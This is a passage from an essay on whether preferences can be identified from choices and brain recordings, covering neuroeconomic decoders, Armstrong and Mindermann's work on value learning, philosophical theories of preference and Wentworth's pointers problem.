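In *A Neural Mechanism in the Human Orbitofrontal Cortex for Preferring High-Fat Foods* (Khorisantono, Huang and colleagues, 2023), 22 people in a scanner tasted milkshakes that varied in fat and sugar, and bid for the chance to drink more, over two days. The researchers measured the friction between pigs' tongues coated with each milkshake to estimate how slippery it would feel in the mouth. Activity patterns in the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) carried information about the value people placed on each milkshake. People whose OFC responded more strongly to slipperiness also ate more fat when they later helped themselves to solid food outside the scanner. Showing that the scan adds information would require it to predict how much fat people eat better than their bids and ratings of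 oiliness do.

The case for adding brain data is clearest when people have a reason to lie. If a town shares the cost of a park according to how much each resident values it, everyone gains by claiming not to care. In 2009, Ian Krajbich and colleagues used brain scans to remove this incentive. Their method bases each person's payment on both her own report and a decoder's estimate from her brain scan, and the decoder only has to be better than chance.

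Suppose a decoder tells high from low values correctly 60 per cent of the time, and a woman who values the park highly would save £1 by saying that she doesn't. The town fines anyone whose report disagrees with the scan. She pays the fine 40 per cent of the time if she tells the truth and 60 per cent of the time if she lies. For an accuracy of $q$, a gain from lying of $g$ and a fine of $F$, honesty pays on average if

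$$F(2q-1) > g.$$

Any fine above £5 is therefore enough. If the fine is £6, the town can give everyone £2.40 in advance, and honest people will break even on average.

In the experiment, Krajbich and colleagues told people how much the public good was worth to them. This let the researchers train the decoder on the correct values and check whether people were honest. Nobody could do this for a real park, so a town would have to train its decoder on something else, such as snacks, and hope that it worked for parks. The calculation also assumes that people can't change their brain activity on purpose, for instance by thinking of something dull.

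### One decision at a time

In 2016, Erin Rich and Joni Wallis used electrodes to record groups of neurons in the OFC of monkeys that were choosing between pictures associated with different rewards. They trained a decoder on trials with one picture and applied it, moment by moment, to trials with two. The activity switched back and forth between the patterns for the two options, as if the monkey were considering each in turn. The switching predicted whether the monkey would decide quickly or hesitate.

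The recordings show which option a monkey was considering at each moment, which is hard to infer from behaviour. A slow response shows only that the monkey hesitated. But the recordings don't settle whether a monkey that keeps returning to one option likes it more or is less sure about it.

Researchers can also estimate preference from neurons without fitting the estimate to choices. In *Reward activity in ventral pallidum tracks satiety-sensitive preference and drives choice behavior*, rats received two rewards whose relative appeal changed during each session. The researchers used the responses of individual neurons in the ventral pallidum, a region deep in the brain, to estimate how the rats' preference changed, then made a separate estimate from the rats' choices. The two estimates generally agreed, including on when the rats were indifferent. This agreement is stronger evidence than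 the success of a decoder trained on choices, because the neural estimate could have differed from the one based on choices. It also means that the recordings mostly confirmed what these rats' choices already showed.

### Inferring the beliefs first

Most decoders look for value and ignore what the animal believes. Xaq Pitkow and colleagues, including Minhae Kwon and Zhengwei Wu, developed a method called inverse rational control that looks for both. It assumes that an animal does what is best given its own rewards and its own, possibly mistaken, model of the task. Write $\theta$ for a set of numbers describing those rewards and that model. The method searches for

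$$\hat\theta = \arg\max_\theta \Pr(\text{actions} \mid \text{observations}, \theta),$$

the set that makes the animal's actions most probable. From $\hat\theta$, researchers can work out what the animal should have believed at each moment. They then look for neural activity that follows these beliefs, check whether it changes over time as the beliefs should, and see how it leads to actions.

A foraging example shows why the neural step could matter. Suppose food appears in an empty box at some point, and an animal opens the box as soon as the chance of finding food, multiplied by the food's value, exceeds an effort of 5. An animal that thinks food has a 10 per cent chance of appearing each second, and values it at 10, opens the box after seven seconds. So does an animal that thinks the chance is 20 per cent and values the food at 6.5. As in the umbrella problem, different beliefs and preferences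 produce the same behaviour, so watching the animals in the same conditions won't distinguish them. The first animal's confidence that the box contains food should be 27 per cent after three seconds and 52 per cent after seven, while the second's should be 49 and 79 per cent. The second animal's confidence rises faster at the start, so a recording of confidence would distinguish them.

Such a recording is difficult to find. In this example, both animals' confidence depends only on how much time has passed, so if the researchers find neurons that track time, a flexible decoder could convert their activity into either animal's confidence curve. The researchers would need to assume that the brain represents confidence in a simple way, or vary the task so that confidence can change independently of time.

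*Rational Thoughts in Neural Codes* (Wu, Kwon, Pitkow and colleagues, 2020) tested the whole procedure on simulated foragers whose brains were artificial neural networks. The procedure recovered the foragers' rewards and mistaken models of the task, and found the corresponding beliefs in the networks' activity. The test shows the method works when its assumption of rationality is true. The method would still produce a $\hat\theta$ for an animal that acts out of habit, but it would represent the habit as a belief or a reward.

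*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a research roadmap by Patrick Mineault and colleagues, proposes a broader search for the brain's objective functions, meaning the quantities that its learning processes increase or reduce. Mineault and his colleagues hope that AI systems with similar objectives would behave more safely. Researchers can look for these objectives with inverse reinforcement learning, or they can train artificial networks on different objectives and see which network's activity most resembles the brain's. The second approach has worked best for vision and hearing, where researchers can give a network and a person the same pictures or sounds. However, networks with different objectives can develop similar activity, so a close match doesn't by itself identify the brain's objective. An objective that explains how the brain learns to see also may not be something the person cares about.

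### What a decoder learns from its training

In 2006, the psychologist Russell Poldrack criticised what he called reverse inference, in which researchers see activity in a region and conclude that a particular mental process is taking place. How far this is justified depends on how often the region is active without that process:

$$\Pr(\text{process} \mid \text{active}) = \frac{\Pr(\text{active} \mid \text{process})\Pr(\text{process})}{\Pr(\text{active})}.$$

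Poldrack applied this to Broca's area, a region known for its role in language. In a database of imaging studies, activity there raised the probability that a task involved language from 50 to only 69 per cent. By the same reasoning, activity in the vmPFC is weak evidence that someone likes what they are looking at.

There is more reason to trust a decoder that has been tested on new choices, because its accuracy is known. But high accuracy doesn't show that it has found value. Smith and colleagues used the whole brain partly because attention and arousal also rise with value, and signals of these helped to predict choices. Their decoder did worse when they restricted it to the vmPFC and ventral striatum. Shuster and Levy could tell high-value from low-value lotteries about 59 per cent of the time using activity in the amygdala, the thalamus or even the cerebellum, which is best known for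 controlling movement. Attention may be a good sign of liking for snacks, but people also pay attention to things they fear. A decoder that relied on attention might therefore misread a fear of spiders as a liking for them.

The choice of training data also affects what the decoder finds. In *Single-Dimensional Human Brain Signals for Two-Dimensional Economic Choice Options*, people chose between bundles of milkshakes and also bid for them. Activity in the ventral striatum, midbrain and OFC varied with the preferences revealed by their choices, while activity in the vmPFC and dorsal striatum varied with their bids. If one of Lichtenstein and Slovic's students chose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot, a decoder trained on his choices would favour the safe bet, and one trained on his prices would favour the long shot. Both decoders could be accurate on new bets without showing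 which of his answers was the mistake.

Shuster and Levy trained their decoder on values calculated from each person's choices. A lottery's value was its chance of winning multiplied by the prize raised to a power that described the person's attitude to risk. At the average power of about 0.6, a 62 per cent chance of 35 shekels is worth more than a 45 per cent chance of 50, although the second pays slightly more on average. If someone avoids risk only because he misunderstands percentages, the misunderstanding becomes part of the value that the decoder learns to predict. Shuster and Levy also left out eight people who chose at random or whose attitude to risk changed between sessions, so the results provide little evidence about people whose preferences are unstable or missing.

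*Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* argues that neuroscience can avoid this circularity. Behaviour can reveal values only through choices, but once researchers have found neurons that reliably follow those values, they can measure value directly from the neurons. The study used such measurements to show where monkeys' choices went wrong when the animals were offered two juices one after the other. The argument works if researchers already trust some choices, because they can train a decoder on those and apply it to choices they don't trust.

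The smoker's doctor could try the same thing by training a decoder on the choices he makes at home and using it at the pub. She would have to assume that his choices at home show what he prefers, and that the same brain activity means the same thing in both places. The second assumption is doubtful, since Cross and colleagues found that signals in the vmPFC change scale from one trial to the next. If he lit up at the pub while the decoder indicated that he wanted to refrain, either he was acting against his preference or the decoder had stopped working. She couldn't use his choices at the pub to find out which, because she doesn't trust them to show what he prefers.

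## Whether full knowledge of the brain would settle what a person prefers

The smoker's doctor couldn't tell whether her decoder had stopped working at the pub or the smoker had acted against his preference. Suppose she had a complete record of his brain, with every neuron, every connection and the rules by which they change. She could then predict everything he would do or say in any situation, and she would also know how his brain produced it. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, that any reward function fits a person's behaviour, doesn't cover how the brain produces that behaviour. She might therefore learn something from the mechanism that she couldn't learn from what he does.

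### One bet, two motives

Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a hand of poker. Alice holds two kings. The five shared cards are a seven, two tens, a queen and a king, which gives her a full house. Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens. If his cards are random, the chance of that is 1 in 990, but he has been playing with great confidence. Alice can call (match his bet and compare hands) or fold (give up).

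Alice may want Bob's money, or she may be attracted to him and hope to put him in a good mood by letting him win. In this hand the two goals are exact opposites. Alice calls, which fits either goal equally well. She may want the money and have worked out the odds from the cards, or she may want to lose and have concluded from Bob's confidence that he has the tens.

Armstrong and Mindermann write a short program for each woman. The value of 0.2 in the table is only an example.

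| | Program for money | Program for love |
|---|---|---|
| Input used | Alice's cards and the shared cards | Bob's behaviour |
| Value of "P_win" in this hand | 0.999 | 0.2 |
| Rule | Call if P_win is above 0.5, otherwise fold | Call if P_win is below 0.5, otherwise fold |
| Result | Call | Call |

Anyone who could read the program would know which woman was playing. Her choices over many hands would also show this, because one program ignores Bob's behaviour and the other ignores the cards. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people could find out what a human Alice wanted by watching her at other times, for instance when she knew Bob's hand. They add that people who do this already assume a great deal about how humans work. Armstrong's *Figuring out what Alice wants* therefore considers an Alice who isn't human.

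The love program shows what the woman wants only if its variable names mean what they seem to mean, and a brain has no variable names. A computer would run the program the same way whatever its variables were called. If someone renames P_win as "P_lose", the rule becomes to call if the chance of losing is below 0.5. The number still falls as Bob looks more confident, so the program now seems to describe a woman who wants the money and thinks that a confident Bob is bluffing, even though its instructions haven't changed.

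In *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II*, Armstrong describes two findings that would each support giving the name P_win to the part that responds to Bob's behaviour. The first is that, each time Bob shows his cards, this part changes in the direction that would make it a better estimate of Alice's chances of winning. The second is that it also takes in Alice's own cards and gives a higher number when they are better.

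Learning is not a perfect guide to whether something in the mind is a model, though. In the word game Codenames, Bob gives the clue "Aquatic" and hopes that Alice will pick "Dolphin". She picks "New York", because her map of the associations in Bob's mind puts the coastal city closer to the clue. Her map becomes less accurate with each round. On this evidence, she might be losing on purpose. Armstrong suggests that the map could still count as a very bad model of Bob if it belongs to a larger system that becomes active whenever Alice sees Bob or thinks about him. How we should classify one part of a mechanism depends on how it connects to the rest.

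### Behaviour, mechanism and labels

Armstrong later distinguished three levels of access to an agent. With black-box access, an observer can find out what the agent would do in any circumstances, which means knowing its policy. With white-box access, the observer can see the mechanism, including what each part computes and which parts feed into which. With structured white-box access, the observer also knows that one part holds beliefs, another holds preferences and another selects actions.

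We could know everything about a person's behaviour without knowing the mechanism that produces it, and everything about the mechanism without knowing which parts of it to label as preferences. Many mechanisms produce the same behaviour, if only because an engineer could always add a part whose output is never used. Armstrong thinks that favouring simple explanations deals with this problem quite well, but it doesn't help with labelling the mechanism's parts.

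The woman with the umbrella may think that the chance of rain is 20 per cent and that a soaking would be 10 units bad, or that the chance is 50 per cent and a soaking would be 4 units bad. Her behaviour fits both. Suppose her brain multiplies the firing rates of two regions, A and B, and she takes the umbrella when the product is large enough. Region A fires at 20 spikes a second and region B at 100. In another woman, who behaves identically, the rates are 50 and 40. A recording distinguishes the two women, which their behaviour could not. If A stands for the chance of rain and B for how bad a soaking would be, the recording also shows how likely each woman thinks rain is and how much she minds getting wet. But multiplication gives the same answer in either order, so a wiring diagram in which both regions feed into the choice would look the same if B stood for the chance of rain and A for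 how bad a soaking would be.

Armstrong calls the premises that narrow down the possible labels "structural assumptions". A minimal one is that information from the senses feeds into beliefs and preferences, which both feed into the selection of actions. This excludes some absurd labellings, but an observer could still swap "belief" and "preference", or call two wires "belief" and "preference" and the whole of the rest of the brain "action selection". The last labelling again describes the indifferent planner, the man who smokes at the pub whatever the rewards are. It is also simpler than the sensible labelling, because nobody has to specify where in the brain the boundaries between the parts lie.

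A stronger assumption is that preferences change more slowly than beliefs. If the woman hears a forecast of a 40 per cent chance of rain, and region A goes from 20 spikes to 40 while region B stays the same, then under this rule A is the belief. But a person may believe all her life that Paris is in France, and can lose her wish for cake within ten minutes of eating a slice. The rule works better if it counts only the effects of new information, since eating a familiar cake changes her appetite without giving her much new information.

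For people, Armstrong would add many more assumptions of this kind, such as that sudden changes of preference tend to accompany personal crises and that red faces and shouting are signs of anger. Somebody has to supply each of these assumptions, because observation reveals only the mechanism. In what Armstrong calls the optimistic scenario, a few of them would be enough to divide a brain into plausible parts. In the pessimistic one, beliefs, preferences and biases are so entangled that even many labelled examples wouldn't separate them. The optimistic scenario looks less likely for the orbitofrontal cortex if, as some neuroscientists propose, it carries a map of the task as well as the values of options.

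### Whether there is anything to label

One of Armstrong's readers objected that preferences may not be a part of the mechanism at all. The brain might contain quantities $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, and observers might then calculate

$$\text{preferences} = f(a,b,c,d),$$

although nothing in the brain calculates $f$. A car's fuel consumption is like this. It depends on the engine, the tyres and the weight, and no component of the car holds it.

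The reply was that every model of an agent exists in the head of some observer, including a model that divides the agent into parts. On this view, preference is one way people interpret each other, and may still be a natural one. This concedes the main point of the objection, but a quantity can be objective even if people must first agree how to calculate it, as engineers do with fuel consumption. If everyone agreed on $f$, full knowledge of the brain would settle what a person prefers. But $f$ could count either what the smoker concludes in calm moments or what moves him at the pub, and facts about his neurons don't determine which to use.

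Another reader thought that prediction would settle the choice, because any system that predicts people well should discover goals for itself. When hockey teams change ends at the start of the second period, a description that includes what each team is trying to do needs one small correction, while a description of the players' movements alone needs rewriting. Armstrong answered that people have an inborn talent for seeing one another in terms of goals and means, so this division may seem simpler to them than it is, and that researchers would have to test this. The hockey argument gives a reason to expect some division into goals and means but, as with the reversed accounts of the smoker, it doesn't show whether a person wants a particular outcome or its opposite.

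A third objection came from a reader who wrote that he knew his own preferences, so a perfect simulation of his brain had to contain them. The simulation would certainly contain his sense of knowing them and everything he would say about them, but an observer would still have to assume that this sense is accurate. That assumption is very modest for most people's preference not to be robbed, and it is larger for the people who explained why they had chosen a face they had in fact rejected.

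### Escaping the theorem by definition

The theorem about behaviour doesn't apply to preferences as Armstrong defines them, because he looks for them in a person's world model. But in *Beyond algorithmic equivalence* he concedes that a similar theorem holds for mechanisms. This version replaces planners with complete algorithms that turn a reward function into a policy. One such algorithm ignores the reward function and follows exactly the same steps as the person's brain. It fits every reward function, so knowing the steps doesn't by itself exclude any.

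Armstrong overcomes this obstacle with a normative assumption that certain features of the mechanism count as preferences. The merit of this assumption is that it may be modest.

He tries out the idea on the influence of irrelevant numbers on prices. Let a person's price for a product be

$$\tfrac{3}{4}V + \tfrac{1}{4}n,$$

where $V$ is her valuation and $n$ is a random number that she has just seen. With a valuation of \$20 and a number of 80, she offers \$35. The valuation averages the outputs of three subroutines, which track how much she needs the product, how she feels on seeing it, and what similar products are worth. Armstrong asks where the number gets in. If it enters through the subroutines for need or for similar products, he would call its influence an error, because a random number has no bearing on either. If it enters through her feelings, it might not be an error, since she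 may simply enjoy naming a price close to a number she has recently heard. As before, the subroutines have to earn their names. The one for similar products might do so by always drawing on memories of similar objects.

A reader objected that an outsider could always detect such differences by varying the inputs and observing the outputs, and doubted that a difference undetectable in this way would matter. Armstrong replied that detection is easy in a simple diagram but much harder in a messy brain. In practice, he wants to combine behaviour with brain structure and scans to learn more than behaviour alone would show, which makes the internal evidence a useful shortcut. His follow-up, also called *Beyond algorithmic equivalence*, adds another kind of internal evidence. A person may predict the prices she will name without allowing for the influence of random numbers. With a suitable normative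 assumption, an observer could treat that mismatch as a sign of bias.

As a claim about what preferences are, however, Armstrong's definition conflicts with some versions of functionalism. Functionalists hold that what makes something a belief or a preference is what it does, whatever it is made of. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) points out that the computational form of this view can be about what a system computes or how it does so. The same distinction applies to preference. Suppose two men would act alike in every possible situation, and both avoid the alley. One pictures a robbery and judges it worse than a safe walk. The other has an enormous list in his head that pairs every situation with a response. If only what they compute matters, they have the same preferences. Under Armstrong's definition they don't, because the man with the list makes no comparison inside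 a world model. The disagreement is unlikely to affect real people, whose brains couldn't hold such a list.

### Preferences as patterns of choice

Whether the brain would settle the smoker's case depends on what a preference is supposed to be. Economists and philosophers have defended several answers.

| View | What a preference is | What would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviourism | A pattern in a person's choices | Choices, including those the person would make if offered them |
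| Mentalism | A state of mind that helps to cause choices | Any evidence about the mind, given a theory of how such states work |
| Dispositionalism | A tendency to choose in certain ways, given certain beliefs | Choices, once the beliefs are known |
| Interpretivism | Whatever the best interpretation of the whole person attributes to them | All the physical facts, given standards for a good interpretation |
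| Eliminativism | Nothing real | Nothing |

The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued in 2008 that standard economics doesn't deal with mental processes, so its concepts are usually unsuitable for describing them. Behaviourists of this kind deny that preferences cause choices. For them, a complete record of the brain would be useful only for predicting choices that nobody has yet observed. The view is attractive because nobody has to decide which brain processes to label as preferences. Economists mostly have data about choices and want to predict other choices, which they can do without knowing the mental processes involved.

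The standard objection is that choices make sense only in light of beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dinner guest, Erna, who is offered the last apple and politely declines. If there had also been an orange, she would have taken the apple. She seems to prefer nothing to an apple in the first case and the reverse in the second. The contradiction disappears if "taking an apple" and "taking the last piece of fruit" are different options, but they differ only because of how Erna sees them.

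Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts that a behaviourist has to refer to the mind to say which options a person is choosing between, and calls for a "limited mentalism" about them. Given the options, she argues, preferences can still be patterns of choice. On this approach, Hausman's Tony chose between Bella Napoli and a trip to a restaurant he thought was shut, so his choice doesn't show that he prefers Bella Napoli to an open Vesuvio.

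Thoma's reply may well rescue behaviourism as an account of what preferences are, but it does not make preferences easier to identify. An observer has to find out what a person believes before he can list her options. He also has to decide how finely to divide them, such as whether smoking at the pub and smoking at home are different options, because no choices could ever conflict if each evening's options counted as new.

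Critics also complain that behaviourist explanations are circular and give no cause. If preferring tea just means choosing tea, saying that a woman prefers tea doesn't explain why she chooses it. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that both complaints rest on a mistaken view of explanation, and that an explanation can work by bringing many facts under one description. For example, a single ranking of ten drinks accounts for what someone would choose from 1,013 different menus of two or more. Such a ranking is useful, but it doesn't help a doctor who wants to know whether her patient smokes against his own preference. If his preference is only a pattern in what he chooses, it is hard to say what that question means.

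### Preferences as states of mind

Mentalists such as Hausman think that the doctor's question makes sense, because a preference may not lead to the matching choice. Their best argument comes from complicated decisions. Someone who picks a university course relies on many beliefs about where each course would lead and many judgements about those results. To understand the choice, an observer has to treat the beliefs and the judgements separately, and neither is itself a choice. People also have preferences about things they can't choose, such as the voter's preference about who wins the election, and these support the mentalist view too.

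To decide whether such states exist, Franz Dietrich and Christian List propose accepting whatever states the best theories in the area refer to. Physicists accept electrons on similar grounds. If the best theory of human behaviour refers to preferences, then people have preferences, and anything that bears on the theory, including neurons, can be evidence about them. For a mentalist, the labelling problem is therefore a matter of discovering whether the smoker's brain contains a preference for quitting, and the doctor needs a good enough theory to find out. Her task is difficult if two theories explain all the evidence equally well but imply different answers.

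Some mentalists deny that machines have preferences. They would say that neither of the poker programs wants money or love, and that the example seems to reveal a motive only because readers imagine a woman behind the code. Even if they are right, the problem of naming the variables would remain for a real woman.

The philosopher Francesco Guala rejected both views in 2019. He argues that preferences are dispositions that depend on beliefs. Glass and porcelain can both be fragile, in the sense that they would shatter if dropped, even though their internal structures differ. Likewise, preferring the road to the alley means being disposed to take the road, given certain beliefs about both, and different mechanisms in different brains could underlie that disposition. This explains why economists can study preferences without committing to any psychology. On Guala's account, a complete brain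 record would identify a preference if the observer could work out what the person would choose under each set of beliefs. The observer would still need to know which brain states are the beliefs. Guala also thinks much of the dispute over behaviourism is about method, particularly how much psychology economists should use, which can vary with what they want to explain.

### Preferences as a mistake

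In 1981, the philosopher Paul Churchland argued that science might give up the concepts of belief and desire, as it gave up phlogiston. Chemists had thought that burning released this substance, but they abandoned the concept when they came to understand combustion. Churchland regarded everyday talk about beliefs and desires as a poor theory, which had hardly improved since ancient Greece and explained almost nothing about sleep, memory or mental illness. If he is right, someone with full knowledge of the brain would find no preferences there and would have no reason to keep looking.

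Hayden and Niv's case against stored economic values gives this view some support, though it counts against utility functions in the brain more than against preferences. Everyday psychology also predicts a great deal. For example, anyone can foresee that a diner who asked for soup will complain if the waiter brings salad, but no neuroscientist could yet predict this from the diner's neurons. Even if a better science replaced the concept of preference, the doctor would still have to decide whether to keep the smoker away from the pub, and she would need some new account of what was good for him by his own standards.

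### Interpreting a whole person

For interpretivists, having preferences means being a creature that others can make sense of by attributing preferences to it. Donald Davidson imagined an interpreter among people whose language she doesn't know. She can't tell what a man means by a sentence without knowing what he believes, or what he believes without knowing what his sentences mean. To get started, she has to assume that he is mostly consistent and mostly right about obvious things. Davidson called this the principle of charity.

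He treated the consistency of preferences in the same way. If A is longer than B and B is longer than C, then A is longer than C, and he thought that a relation without this property could hardly be length. Likewise, an interpreter should try to read "prefers" so that preferences never form a cycle. If a woman seems to prefer job A to B, B to C and C to A, the interpreter should look for another description, such as that the woman changes her mind about what matters from one comparison to the next. This makes consistency part of what preferring means, so people who seem to have cyclical preferences count as hard to interpret, never as evidence that preferences can be cyclical.

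Colin McGinn (1986), in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, argues that if interpretation had to be charitable, the philosophical worry that our beliefs about the external world might be false could never arise. He finds that absurd and concludes that an interpreter can attribute beliefs without charity.

David Lewis poses the version closest to the question of full knowledge. In *Radical interpretation* (1974), he imagines starting from all the physical facts about a man called Karl and working out what Karl believes, what he desires and what his words mean. Lewis wants the answers in both Karl's language and the interpreter's. If Karl spoke a kind of pig Latin, for example, the interpreter would learn that he believes snow is white and also which sentence he would use to express it.

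The physical facts don't yield the answers by themselves, so Lewis adds constraints. His principle of Rationalization requires Karl's beliefs and desires to give him good reasons for what he does. His principle of Charity requires Karl to believe and desire roughly what he ought to, which is more or less what the interpreter would believe and desire after living Karl's life. The other principles concern language. Speakers are generally truthful, the meanings of their sentences follow a reasonably simple system, and their beliefs normally show in what they are disposed to say. Karl's attitudes must also be the same when expressed in either language. Lewis would use Rationalization and Charity to get from Karl's behaviour and life history to his attitudes, and only then work out what his words mean. He had trouble stating how desires should show in speech, which is a problem for anyone who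 hopes to learn preferences by asking.

These constraints are normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. Rationalization is an assumption about the planner. It rules out the indifferent account of the smoker, on which he has no reason for anything he does, but not the greedy account, on which he simply wants to do whatever he does in each situation and so always has an excellent reason. Charity has to exclude the greedy account, because nobody ends up with such wants after an ordinary life. It also excludes the reversed accounts, in which he hates everything that people usually like and pursues it by mistake.

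The constraints work well for the umbrella. If rain has followed one grey sky in five throughout the woman's life, Charity suggests that she puts the chance at about 20 per cent, and her behaviour then shows that a soaking is 10 units bad. For the man who avoids the alley, the answer depends on his past. If a neighbour once told him about robbers, he had reason to believe in them, and the best interpretation is that he is mistaken about the danger. If he never had any such evidence, the best interpretation under Charity is that he dislikes the smell, which will be wrong if he in fact believes in the robbers for no reason.

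The smoker sets the constraints against each other. If he likes smoking in company, he acts sensibly in both places but wants something that harms him. If he wants to quit, his desire is sensible, but he acts on it only at home. Suppose an interpreter scores each account from 0 to 1 on Rationalization and on Charity, and gives Rationalization a weight of $w$ out of 1. Liking to smoke in company might score 1 and 0, and wanting to quit might score 0.5 and 1. The first account is then better if

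$$w > 0.5w + (1-w),$$

which is true when $w$ is more than two thirds. Nothing in the smoker's brain fixes that weight, and Lewis gives no figure for it.

Lewis hoped the constraints would leave only one perfect solution. He wrote that if someone proved they allowed two seriously different ones, this would show that some constraints were still missing. He may be right, but new constraints would have to come from the interpreter, and different interpreters could supply different ones. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) also found his original problem too individualistic, because Karl is not the only one of his kind. If other people's brains matter too, a state that normally keeps people from smoking might count as a desire to quit even in a man it fails to stop. The doctor would then need to know about other people's brains as well as the man's.

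In *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2020), Robert Williams defends a similar view and shows why consistency alone is too weak a requirement. An interpreter could make sense of all Karl's actions by attributing to him the belief that the world ends just beyond his immediate surroundings, along with desires to match. Williams excludes this interpretation by also requiring Karl to be reasonable, which means believing what his evidence supports and acting for decent reasons. Williams would not regard these normative assumptions as a defect, because he thinks standards of reasonableness help determine what people think and want. The doctor would still need a standard precise enough to decide between the smoker's health and his evenings with friends.

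Other interpretivists expect more than one answer. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* traces to W. V. Quine the thesis that there is no uniquely correct way of determining what people mean and believe. Daniel Dennett defends a moderate form of this thesis in "Real Patterns" (1991). He suggests that a pattern in some data is real if a description that uses it is shorter than listing the data item by item. Attributing beliefs and desires to people passes this test easily, because it predicts their behaviour with far less effort than physics would. But two interpretations can pass it equally well while making different errors. Suppose a simple account of the smoker predicts 90 per cent of his choices on 1,000 evenings. Recording the exceptions efficiently takes about 469 bits, compared with 1,000 for the whole list of choices.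 A more complicated account predicts 95 per cent, and its exceptions take 286 bits. If the complicated account takes 183 more bits to state, the two are equally good, and Dennett doesn't think any deeper fact would make one of them correct.

Dennett's view fits the smoker better than it fits the man in the alley. People can disagree about the smoker while agreeing on every fact about what he does, feels and says. But the man in the alley fears robbers, and that fear involves a specific expectation. If his brain goes through the steps of imagining a robbery whenever he reaches the corner, an interpretation that leaves this out misses a pattern.

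Another difficulty is that we can't tell what Alice wants from her brain alone, because we also need to know how Bob plays. *Lewis on Intentionality* (Stalnaker 2004) gives the rough idea of Lewis's account, which is that the correct interpretation of everything a person thinks is the admissible one that comes closest to making it true. Alice's love program contains a number that falls as Bob looks more confident. If Bob's confidence usually means that he has good cards, the number is accurate as an estimate of Alice's chance of winning, so she calls in order to lose. If Bob usually bluffs, the number is accurate as an estimate of her chance of losing, so she calls to win his money, even though the code is the same.

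## What a person's preferences refer to in the world

The meaning of the number in Alice's program depends partly on how Bob plays, so facts outside a person's head can help to show what a part of her mind is about. Sometimes there may be no such fact. Suppose everyone agrees that a woman wants the ghosts of her ancestors to be happy. If there are no ghosts, it is hard to see what would count as giving her what she wants.

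The AI safety researcher John Wentworth uses this example in *The Pointers Problem* (2020), but the difficulty also affects preferences about things that exist. Suppose the woman's brother went missing ten years ago, and she hopes that he is living happily somewhere. A forged letter might convince her that he is, but it wouldn't fulfil her hope, because she cares about his happiness and not her estimate of it. Yet happiness, like trees and cars, is a latent variable in her world model, which means she infers it from what she sees and hears, and a better model might not contain a matching variable. Wentworth's pointers problem is to work out which things in the world, if any, correspond to the variables a person cares about, and what "correspond" means.

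### Two gaps in the evidence from choices

Wentworth sets out the problem for an ideal agent that never makes mistakes. Its world model is a causal diagram, which lists variables $X$ and draws arrows from causes to effects. The agent takes the action $a$ that maximises

$$E[u(X) \mid do(a)],$$

the average utility that its model predicts if it takes that action. Most of the variables in $X$ are latent, and the utility $u$ depends mainly on those.

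The agent's choices depend only on its estimates of these variables, so they don't show whether it cares about anything beyond the estimates. Suppose a woman values the happiness of a friend abroad at 10. When the friend smiles on a video call, the woman thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the friend is happy, and when the friend doesn't smile, the woman is sure the friend isn't happy. A call with a smile is then worth 9 to the woman on average. Someone who cared only about the smiles, and valued each call with a smile at 9, would usually make the same choices.

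An observer could separate these two by offering to pay the friend to smile, which only the second would welcome. But a subtler alternative survives every test of this kind. Let $O$ be the complete record of what the woman observes and does. Whatever rule she follows in choosing her actions,

$$E[u(X)] = E\big[\,E[u(X)\mid O]\,\big].$$

Someone who cared only about her own record, and scored it by the inner average, would therefore act exactly like the woman in every situation. Smiles she had paid for would already count for less in that score. The difference between the two people matters to a helper who knows more than the woman does. A neighbour who sees the friend crying after each call has a reason to step in on the woman's behalf if she cares about her friend, but not if she cares only about the record.

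Choices also reveal little about anything the agent can't affect. If the woman's utility is the sum of a part for her friend and a part for strangers whom she will never influence, then

$$E[u \mid do(a)] = E[u_{\text{friend}} \mid do(a)] + E[u_{\text{strangers}}].$$

The last term is the same for every action, so it cancels when she compares two. Her choices are therefore consistent with wishing the strangers well, not caring about them or wishing them harm. She doesn't have to work out the term, which is how Wentworth's agent can value the happiness of people it has never thought about. An observer could let her affect some of the strangers by offering her the chance to donate to them, but nobody can offer her a choice that affects people who died a century ago.

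She could just say that she wishes them well. But Wentworth shows that an AI system that relies on people's answers has its own problems. If the system asks people to rank pictures of possible worlds, they will rank a world with mass graves in the news low but overlook a massacre that no picture shows. The system might conclude that people prefer massacres to stay hidden. It could instead describe its possible actions and ask people to rank those. But people can't foresee all the effects of an action, and some actions may not fit their world models at all, as genetic engineering would not have fitted a medieval farmer's.

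So a helper who uses the woman's model of the world will repeat her mistakes, but a better model may not include the things she cares about.

### Concepts and their connotations

Armstrong's 2019 agenda needs to solve what philosophers call the symbol grounding problem, because an observer can't use a partial preference such as "I wish I was rich" without knowing which part of the brain stands for being rich. Armstrong's answer is that a variable inside the brain stands for something outside it if knowing the variable helps to predict that thing. For example, if some pattern of activity in a woman's brain is strong when she has plenty of money and weak when she doesn't, it is a candidate for her concept of being rich.

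Many other things vary with money, such as security, status and a large house. Armstrong calls the concepts that normally go together with a given concept its web of connotations. He thinks it hardly matters in ordinary life which of several closely correlated things a symbol stands for, and partial preferences mostly concern ordinary life.

An observer can easily find meaningless matches between brain states and the world. Suppose he records a woman's brain on ten days, four of them rainy, and her brain is in a slightly different state each day. He can define a variable that equals 1 in exactly the four rainy-day states. It matches the weather on all ten days but doesn't help him predict the weather on the eleventh. Armstrong calls this overfitting and concludes that an observer must be careful about which inner variables to allow. Allowing only simple variables and testing them on new days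 would help, though somebody still has to decide what counts as simple.

Correlations from ordinary life also may not hold in new situations. Armstrong's example is a preference for "natural" products. He suggests that the word has connotations of "healthy", "traditional" and "non-polluting", and that an observer could apply these to new cases where "natural" no longer has a clear meaning. Suppose a shopper scores each food 1 or −1 on each of the three, and each food she has met has the same score on all three. Any positive weights then predict the same purchases. A new gene-edited wheat scores 1 for "healthy", 1 for "non-polluting" and −1 for "traditional". She should buy it if "traditional" has less than half of the total weight, but her past purchases don't show whether it does.

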